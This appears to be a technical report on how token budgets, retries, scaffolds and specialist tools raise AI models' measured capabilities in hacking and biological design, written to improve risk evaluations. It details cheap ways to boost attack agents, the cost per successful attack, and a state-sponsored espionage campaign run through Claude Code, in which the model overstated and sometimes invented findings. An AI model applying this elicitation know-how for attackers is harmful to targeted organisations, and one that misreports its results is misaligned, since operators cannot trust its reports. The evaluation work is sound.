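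A plain loop can't make good use of a large token budget. It has to stop when the context window is full, and it also stops when the model submits an answer, even if most of the budget is left.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) removed both obstacles from a ReAct scaffold. The AISI-led study ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier steps with a summary written by the model, a technique called compaction. The model could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it reported only that the answer had been saved. The scaffold ended a run if the model kept submitting the same answer.

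Retries helped on every benchmark. After the first submission, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 points without that feedback. Testers should therefore give the agent only the feedback the actor would have. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a novice following laboratory advice may not find out for weeks.

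These scores count a run as successful if any of its answers was right, which assumes that the user can identify the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Compaction can also have drawbacks, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can also spend a budget on several separate attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in $c$ of $n$ runs, the standard estimate for that task is

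$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 78%.

Testers need to calculate this for each task and then average the results, because they can't derive it from the overall success rate alone. In the previous section's example, ten attempts with a perfect checker raised a 20% success rate to 89%, but that holds only if the model has a 20% chance on every task. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but its pass@10 is still 20%.

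Ten full-length attempts use ten times as many tokens as one, so a fair comparison gives the ten attempts together the same total as the single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues did this with totals of 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million for SWE-bench Pro and 10 million for the other benchmarks. HealthBench consists of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors.

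| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, same total | Total at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Splitting the token budget into several short attempts works well on questions that a model can answer in one go. On tasks that require many steps, it helps only if each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one.

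The HealthBench gain is probably too large. A small language model marked the answers, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models by more than 0.2 on a scale where full marks are 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high. But pass@10 needs only one passing mark out of ten attempts, so a single score that is too high can turn a failure into a pass.

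The best split of the token budget may be somewhere between one run and ten. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on problems without a known best answer, such as making a program run faster. They used Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, to compare the best solution found at each budget. Among $n+m$ equally good independent attempts, each is equally likely to produce the best solution, so the odds that a group of $n$ beats a group of $m$ are $n$ to $m$. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so independent attempts should gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

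A single long run often gained faster than this at first and then more slowly. On one packing puzzle, the change came at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens between about three runs. Three runs did beat one long run by 264 points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short runs by 355 points (about 89%). Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit to an approach early and then find it increasingly hard to change. A fresh run can start with a different approach.

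### What larger budgets revealed about hacking

Until late 2025, giving models a larger budget in hacking tests seldom changed the results, because most models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that this was no longer true. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI notes that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

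The effect on the time horizon is larger. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that raising the token limit from 2.5 to 50 million increased a frontier model's 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which affects any conversion of budget gains into months of progress.

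A fixed token limit lowers the time horizon because longer tasks need more tokens, so agents run out on those tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this growth with task length from using more tokens on a task of the same size. To treat short and long tasks evenly, testers can set a limit that grows with the length of the task.

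The 14-hour figure is rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. That analysis kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The July estimate comes from a fitted curve, which extends beyond the data unless AISI had added longer tasks by then. The low limit remains useful for comparing models over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

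AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 to 100 million, with no plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, so a relative gain of 59% would take it to between 15 and 16. The operator needed money for the extra tokens but no particular skill to get these gains.

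Among later models, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. No model that AISI tested had finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. According to the US standards agency NIST, the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. These networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

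Even the largest of these runs are cheap. The table combines the costs from AISI's study with Irregular and those in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Test | Limit per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular's hacking tasks | 1,000 turns | Under $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for most others, nearly $100 for a few |
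| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 100 million tokens | About $85 |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | 100 million tokens | About $46 |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens | $1.19 |

A novice with $1,000 could pay for 11 full runs of Opus 4.6 or about 840 of DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far through the network. Testing is expensive because testers repeat such runs over many tasks and models.

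### Where extra tokens do little

On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. All six models had stopped improving within the usual budget. An agent answering a medical question has no program to run and no attack to try, so it has little to learn from working longer. The effect of a larger budget also depends on the task within security. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) report in *Beyond Success Rate* that agents don't improve with budget at investigating attacks on a company's systems the way they do at attacking. Success in investigations depends more on using tools carefully and knowing where to look in the records.

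In AISI's results on software tasks, most of the improvement from larger token budgets comes before the top of the range that published tests use. Its July summary reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks because they measured from the top of that range, which is about 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-bench Pro. Some published tests stop at the equivalent of 1 million tokens or less and would miss most of the improvement.

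The two small gains also have different implications for larger budgets. On SWE-bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points, so the curve is almost flat. Quadrupling the budget likewise barely helped Claude Code on METR's software tasks. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, so the gain of 1.3 points is equivalent to almost 3 points per doubling, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

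*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that higher token use wasn't associated with higher success on coding tasks. But agents use more tokens when they are struggling, so this is weaker evidence against large budgets than it seems. To learn what a larger budget adds, testers have to rerun the same tasks with a higher limit.

The token budget at which one model's performance levels off may be too small for the next model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off at some budget in every period studied, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. A developer that reuses an old budget could therefore underestimate a newer model's capabilities.

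### How to choose the budget

1. Set the highest limit from the actor's resources. Dividing the money available for one attempt by the price of tokens gives a limit that has a reason behind it, unlike the customary one.

2. Run each task several times at that limit, with compaction and retries, and record the token count at which each run first succeeds. The score at any lower limit is the share of runs that had succeeded by then, so one set of long runs gives the whole curve. METR (2026) warns that this matches separate shorter runs only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent that knows its budget is small may choose a quicker strategy, so testers who tell it the limit should make separate runs at each one.

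3. Plot the score against the logarithm of the budget, and measure the slope at the end. McFadyen and colleagues use

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

where $y(B)$ is the score at the highest budget $B$. They count a curve as flat if $g$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. With only 100 runs, a single late success gives a slope of 3.3, so a small test can't measure the slope finely enough to establish a plateau.

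4. Check why the failed runs stopped. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34% of runs used up their tokens, and a higher limit might have rescued some of them. On the other four benchmarks, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself. Fresh attempts or a different scaffold would be more likely to help those.

5. Calculate the cost per success at each budget, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

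6. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, report the score as a lower bound, together with the limit and the slope.

Cost per success matters because a low success rate can make a model look safer than it is. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a harder network attack, the success rate was 4.16% and a success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either. Cost per success is a suitable measure for attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing when they fail. The success rate of a single attempt matters more for a state that gets one chance at a well-guarded system.

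On a hard task, the cost per success is very high at small budgets because almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to runs that were never going to succeed. AISI suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending. That budget is the most economical for an attacker, but a wealthy attacker can spend more and solve more tasks, so testers who want to represent such an attacker need a larger budget.

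If no run succeeds, testers should report how much they spent. Zero successes in 100 runs at $1 each are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%, at which each success would cost only about $33.

### Estimating the score at a budget nobody has tested

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens and gains 6 points with every doubling. Its score at budget $B$, in millions of tokens, is then

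$$S(B)=20+6\log_2(B/2.5).$$

| Budget in tokens | 2.5 million | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 26% | 32% | 38% | 44% | 50% |

If the capability threshold were 50%, a developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would measure 32% and might conclude that the model was well below the threshold. Doubling the token budget three more times would bring the result to 50%. This slope is realistic, since AISI's illustration has performance rising from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling.

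The line can't continue forever, because it would pass 100%, and it may bend long before that. Small errors in the slope also add up with each doubling. The score at 80 million tokens would be 42.5% if the true gain were 4.5 points per doubling, and 57.5% if it were 7.5 points.

The smooth curve of score against token budget is an average over tasks that behave quite differently. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al.) shows that a model's chance of solving any one task tends to rise over a narrow range of budgets. The overall curve climbs steadily only if the test set contains tasks that become solvable at each successive budget. If several tasks need between 40 and 80 million tokens, the score may jump over that range. If none do, it will stay flat, even if the model could solve tasks outside the set that need that many.

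Runs with small token budgets can still be informative. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, although the full evaluation used 107 tasks with five runs each at 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what risk assessors need to know.

Testing at the higher budget is better when the extrapolated line could reach a threshold. At the price of the Opus runs on The Last Ones, an 80-million-token attempt costs about $68, so one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost at most $6,800.

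## Gains in hacking and biological capability from downstream tools

Most of the evidence on scaffolds and tools comes from ordinary tasks, such as repairing software and answering hard questions. Risk assessments are about hacking and weapons, and gains on ordinary tasks may not carry over to these. In hacking, researchers who ran the same model with and without specialist tools have found some very large gains, mainly on small problems whose answers a program can check. In biology, the gain measured so far is small, but the experiments are too weak to show that it will stay small.

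### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and in XBOW's platform

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a Linux machine with common attack tools and tested it on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, measuring the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. On five simulated networks, the main GPT-5 model completed no scenario without hints. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk, but warned that its results were probably lower bounds because more scaffolding or better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance".

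Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI on its own challenges, with 50 turns per attempt and techniques meant to draw out the model's best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It did better than o3, but Irregular expected it to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own summary, Irregular describes runs in which the model found the right approach but failed to act on it, sometimes because it had low confidence that the approach would work. A scaffold that made the model try the approaches it found might make some of those runs succeed.

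Eight days after OpenAI published the card, XBOW, which sells automated security testing, announced much stronger results. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that XBOW's agent passed 79% of the company's internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with the previous mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. When XBOW repeated a public demonstration on live websites, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The platform gives the model tools suited to language models, divides the job among specialised agents under a coordinator, and checks each finding before reporting it.

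Together, the two publications look like a measurement of what a better scaffold adds, but XBOW kept its platform and changed the model. Let $m_1$ be GPT-5, $m_0$ the earlier mix, $x$ XBOW's platform and $o$ OpenAI's scaffold. XBOW measured

$$S(m_1,x)-S(m_0,x)=79-55=24 \text{ points},$$

which is the gain from a new model in a fixed scaffold. The gain from the platform would be

$$S(m_1,x)-S(m_1,o)$$

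on the same tasks, and neither publication gives that figure. OpenAI's challenges included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, while XBOW's examples are mostly flaws in websites. OpenAI did not test a bare model either, since GPT-5 had attack tools and many attempts. And XBOW has a commercial interest in crediting its platform.

The case does support the narrower conclusion that a new model can match its predecessor in one test and clearly beat it in another. GPT-5 and o3 performed similarly in OpenAI's scaffold, but de Moor and Ziegler had got little benefit from o3 in theirs, and GPT-5 did better there than any other model they had tried. Their platform may help GPT-5 more than it helps o3, or GPT-5 may simply be better at attacking websites. It is hard to tell which without a score for o3 on XBOW's benchmark. An assessor who argues that a new model is no more dangerous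 than the last one should therefore compare the two in more than one scaffold and on more than one kind of target.

XBOW's platform already existed when OpenAI released GPT-5, so OpenAI could in principle have measured any gain from it before release. XBOW tested how well its agent finds and exploits flaws in websites, which is a smaller task than carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended network, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the threshold.

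### The same models with and without hacking tools

An older experiment includes the comparison missing from the GPT-5 case. In early 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included tests of finding and exploiting memory errors in programs, and concluded that language models were not good at this. In Meta's test, the model received a program's source code and had to give a single answer. It could not write out its reasoning or run the program.

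Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this set-up was unrealistically hard. They built Naptime, a system that let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking. They ran the same models on the same tests, with up to 16 steps per attempt. The table gives the scores, out of 1, on one of the two sets of tests.

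| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The two stronger models went from near failure to near-perfect scores, while GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly gained. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can chain several tool calls together. This fits the view of Goemans and colleagues that simple additions help less as models improve, while complex systems can help more. Much of Gemini 1.5 Flash's apparent inability also came from a prompt that didn't make the task clear. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model that it had to find and exploit a flaw, its score after 20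 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

In the second set of tests, tools and retries helped more in combination than their separate gains would suggest. After Glazunov and Brand removed an accidental shortcut from the tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with one attempt and no tools. It scored 0.32 with twenty attempts and no tools, and also with one attempt and tools. With both tools and twenty attempts, it scored 0.55. Each change alone added 6 points, while the two together added 29, which is 17 more than the sum of their separate gains.

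The tools do not account for all of these gains, because Naptime also let the models reason at length, which Meta's prompt did not. The programs were artificial and always contained a flaw, whereas in real work much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought that such systems needed to improve substantially before they would matter to professional researchers. Still, one of the models that Meta had judged weak later got full marks on the same tests, which makes the comparison a clear example of elicitation headroom in a dangerous domain.

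### How much an attacker could add for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. The Princeton-led study used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that was already well behind the frontier, in a scaffold from an earlier academic benchmark. The budget was eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker had five ways to spend it:

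1. Try each task again from the beginning.
2. Allow more rounds of commands and results within an attempt.
3. After a failure, have the model read the record of the attempt and write better instructions for the next one.
4. Fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
5. Have the model redesign the agent's workflow, keeping the version that does best on practice tasks.

The main test used 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unimproved agent had a success rate of 0.58 with one attempt per task. The third method raised this rate the most, by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 0.81.

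Most of that gain came from repeated attempts. A single attempt left about 16 of the 36 tasks unsolved, and ten ordinary attempts left 7.3 on average. Rewriting the instructions across ten attempts lowered that only slightly, to 6.7. A release assessment would therefore include most of the improvement if it reported the chance of success in ten attempts, but not if it reported only a single attempt.

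Fine-tuning also worked, although the model had only 33 successful attempts to learn from. Longer training made its attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of trying repeatedly.

The agent did much worse on harder tasks. In an average run, it solved fewer than 3 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from more demanding competitions, and fewer than 7 of 200 from a university competition. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds made almost no difference on either. Cheap methods seem to make a model more reliable at tasks already within its reach, and the study gives little reason to expect a 40% gain on tasks far beyond it. However, Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded web search, human expertise and help from stronger models, all of which a real attacker could use.

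Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call a target "non-stateful" if the attacker can return it to its starting condition or work on identical copies, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A "stateful" target keeps the effects of earlier attempts, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. The first and third methods need a fresh start after each failure, so they work only on non-stateful targets. The gain of more than 40% applies to non-stateful targets.

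If the effects of failed attempts persist on the target, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more of the budget. Fine-tuning used 7.1 of the eight hours, including collecting the examples and testing the result. Real attackers may fall between the two situations, because they can practise on a copy of a defended system. AISI's cyber ranges are undefended, so they don't test how an agent performs when a failed attempt has consequences.

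### Purpose-built systems in real use

Naptime developed into Big Sleep, the agent behind the early "zero day" discovery that Goemans and colleagues use as an example of systems gain. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it the day it was reported to them. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Willison, 2024) says the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Without tools, the same model had scored 0.02 on Meta's test, even with 20 attempts. A tester who saw only that result would hardly have expected the model to find a new flaw in well-tested software.

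The discovery doesn't show how large the gain was, because a single success doesn't reveal how many searches failed or what the model could have found with simpler tools. Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team's view that a fuzzer built for the target, which would feed the software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something broke, would probably have been at least as effective. Big Sleep therefore showed that a language model with tools could do this work, but not that it added much to what skilled attackers already had in 2024.

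Google's *A summer of security* has since described another flaw in SQLite, which only attackers knew about until Big Sleep found it with the help of leads from Google's threat intelligence staff. Those leads were private, so this is partly an asset gain, and the tools don't account for all of it. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google declined to explain how the agent had stopped the attackers, which makes the case hard to examine further.

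Attackers have also built scaffolds around AI models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a framework that coordinated several copies of the model, tracked progress across sessions and connected them mainly to ordinary open-source security tools. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

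That percentage measures a share of the labour, not how much the framework improved the model. Anthropic had no comparison with the same group using Claude Code as sold, or no AI at all. The group was also well resourced and might have succeeded against some of its targets anyway. The group's choice of tools is more informative for assessors. A test team could have obtained nearly all of them, so the main thing missing from an ordinary test would have been the framework that joined them.

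Even with the framework, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Because the group was using Anthropic's own service, the company was able to ban the group's accounts over the following ten days.

### Models with biological design software

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it was. The safeguards for that level were therefore already in place, regardless of how much new tools might add to the model's capabilities. Developers who want to argue that a model is below a biological threshold need better evidence about how tools affect its capabilities, and three studies from 2026 provide some.

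*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with and without tools. It gave 15 models 30 tasks in proposing changes to proteins with potentially harmful effects. Each model first answered from its own knowledge, then revised its answer over up to four rounds with evidence from six biological design tools. Wang and colleagues scored the designs against 187,695 existing laboratory measurements, so they didn't have to make any of them.

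With tools, the share of designs among the riskiest tenth of the measured variants rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for random choices. The average risk score rose by 0.116 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues describe this as a significant amplification of risk, but a gain of about 2 percentage points is small next to the models' 11-point lead over random choices without tools.

Even that gain may not come from the tools. The models revised their answers while using the tools, and revision alone can improve an answer. Wang and colleagues ran a control in which the models revised without tools, but its results were too noisy to separate the two effects. Some tools also measured the wrong property for the task, and some models' designs got worse when they relied on them. However, the experiment may have understated the possible gain, because it used low reasoning effort wherever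 the provider allowed it, which may have limited how well the models used the evidence.

Models that did worse without tools tended to gain more, the opposite of the pattern in Naptime. The correlation was −0.42, which could be chance with only 15 models. Part of it also comes from how gains are calculated, because a model that scores low by chance in the first round has more room to rise in the next. If the difference from Naptime is real, it may be because a Naptime agent had to combine several tools to make progress, while these biological tools returned evidence that even a weaker model could use.

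Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested whether models could operate protein design software at all. They divided a design project into eight steps, and each of 15 models tried every step ten times. Seven models refused everything. Of the other eight, only Gemini 3 Pro completed every step perfectly at least once. Its success rates were 30% on two of the steps, 50% and 60% on two more, and 100% on the other four. Multiplying them gives a rough chance of completing the whole project in one try:

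$$0.3\times0.3\times0.5\times0.6\approx 0.03.$$

Even this 3% depended on help from Cai and colleagues, who had divided the project into steps, installed the software and supplied correct results from earlier steps where the next one needed them. They did not test the designs in a laboratory, partly for safety. Human experts did at least as well as the models at running one of the design programs, but the best models did better at planning the work and choosing among finished designs. The seven models that refused included several of the most capable in the study, which leaves a large gap in the results.

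*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents biological software and three tasks, one of which was to write a program for a liquid-handling robot. All the models tested beat the median human expert on every task. The experts averaged only 20% to 33% with up to five hours per task, so beating them doesn't imply that a model is reliable. But two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs.

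OpenAI had reported in 2025 that a version of GPT-5 with its refusals removed scored 15%, slightly below the human average, on what appears to be the same robot task. If the tools stayed much the same, the rise from 15% to 100% within a year came from newer models. That gain is far larger than the one from design tools in *DRYLAB-Bench*, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A tool may become very useful with a newer model even if it seemed almost useless with the previous one.

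Neither *ABLE* nor *ABC-Bench* tests models without tools, so their results show what the combined systems can do but not how much the tools contribute. *DRYLAB-Bench* compares performance with and without tools but lacks a reliable control. None of the three measures how much a novice could achieve with such a system, or whether success on the computer leads to success in the lab with a dangerous design. All three cover only proteins and DNA, so their results don't show how much specialist software adds in chemistry.

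### Why automatic checking favours hacking

Scaffold designers can improve a system quickly when they can easily check whether each attempt worked. This is often possible in hacking, where they can see whether a program crashed or a capture-the-flag agent found the hidden string. Glazunov and Brand made "Perfect Verification" one of their design principles for this reason. Wei and colleagues add that successful attacks can pay well, so attackers may be willing to fund many attempts.

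In biology, the decisive check is usually a laboratory experiment. Wang and colleagues consider such experiments too expensive to use at scale, and dangerous when the design itself is harmful. Design software offers a quick prediction instead, but it can be wrong. In the earlier example of an imperfect checker, extra attempts could not raise the success rate above 71%, and the limit is much lower when good designs are rare. Suppose a share $p$ of designs would work, and that the software accepts all of those along with a share $f$ of the bad ones. The share of accepted designs that work is

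$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

If 1% of designs would work and the software wrongly accepts 10% of the rest, only about 9% of the accepted designs would work. Generating more designs makes the list of accepted designs longer but doesn't raise that percentage.

The protein design project in *ABLE* shows how much checking each step could help. At Gemini 3 Pro's success rates, someone who could recognise every failure and repeat only the failed step would need about 14 step attempts on average to finish the project. Someone who could check only the final result would need about 37 complete runs, or nearly 300 step attempts. But Cai and colleagues scored the two least reliable steps against published research, and a person working on a new problem would have no published results to check against.

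Some parts of laboratory work are easy to check, however. In three real experiments with a harmless DNA kit, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the robot's program. A person passed on the error messages, and the model consistently corrected each fault after seeing the message once. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better here than in simulation, where it had a program for checking its work but didn't always use it thoroughly. Error messages catch mistakes in code, but the researchers still had to sequence the DNA to find out whether it had been assembled correctly. Better scaffolds should therefore improve the software side of laboratory work first.

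Checks in hacking can also be wrong. XBOW's validators accepted some false findings from GPT-5, and the operators of the 2025 campaign had to recheck Claude's output. A check also helps little if the first failed attempt alerts the defender.

The same checks help a developer that searches for better hacking scaffolds before release. For dangerous biology, the developer has to rely on software predictions, old measurements and harmless substitutes, so a small measured gain is weaker evidence that the true gain is small.

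## Putting gains on a common scale and forecasting them

Better scaffolds and tools have added 8 points on METR's software tasks, 44 points on reading charts and 2 points on protein design. These gains can't be compared directly, because a point means something different on each test. To put gains on a common scale, researchers have mainly estimated how much extra training compute, or how many months of ordinary AI progress, would have the same effect. Both estimates are rough, and forecasts based on them are rougher.

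### Why percentage points can't be compared

Forecasters often treat a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's underlying ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}},$$

where $x$ is a measure of ability, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the benchmark. Increasing $ax+b$ by 1 takes a score from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The same improvement is therefore worth 13, 23 or 6 points, depending on where the model started.

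Comparing odds (the ratio of successes to failures) corrects for the starting point, since all three rises multiply the odds by about 2.7. It doesn't correct for differences in $a$. A small improvement can take a model from failing most of a benchmark's tasks to solving most of them if the tasks are all about equally hard, but it moves the score only a little if their difficulty varies widely.

### Compute-equivalent gain

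Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the performance $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement. The training should be compute-optimal, which means that no smaller amount of compute could have reached $p$.
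2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach $p^*$ without the enhancement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

Davidson and colleagues put $C$ at $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations for Toolformer, the small tool-using model that did better than GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations. Reaching Toolformer's performance without tools would therefore take at least as much compute as GPT-3 used, so

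$$\frac{C'}{C}>\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}}\approx 20.$$

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it. The gain also varies by task. On question answering, a comparison with another large model gives a gain of more than 7, but on translation Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool.

When no such larger model exists, Davidson and colleagues assume that performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. In one mathematics experiment, 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of checking answers raised it by 8 points. The compute-equivalent gain from better checking is therefore $200^{8/20}\approx 8$.

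### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The table shows five of these enhancements, each measured on a kind of test suited to it.

| Enhancement | Kind of test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
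| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Several kinds of reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
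| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Mathematics | Over 67 | 10% | Unchanged |

The one-time costs were low, typically under 1% of the cost of training the model. The survey estimates that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, and 0.1% of that would be $50,000. These figures exclude labour, which can be substantial. The improved answer-checking method relied on 800,000 human judgements, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

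Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced each technique instead of running their own experiments, and researchers tend to choose benchmarks that favor their technique. The Toolformer estimate also compares models from different families, so differences in training data or design could explain part of the gap.

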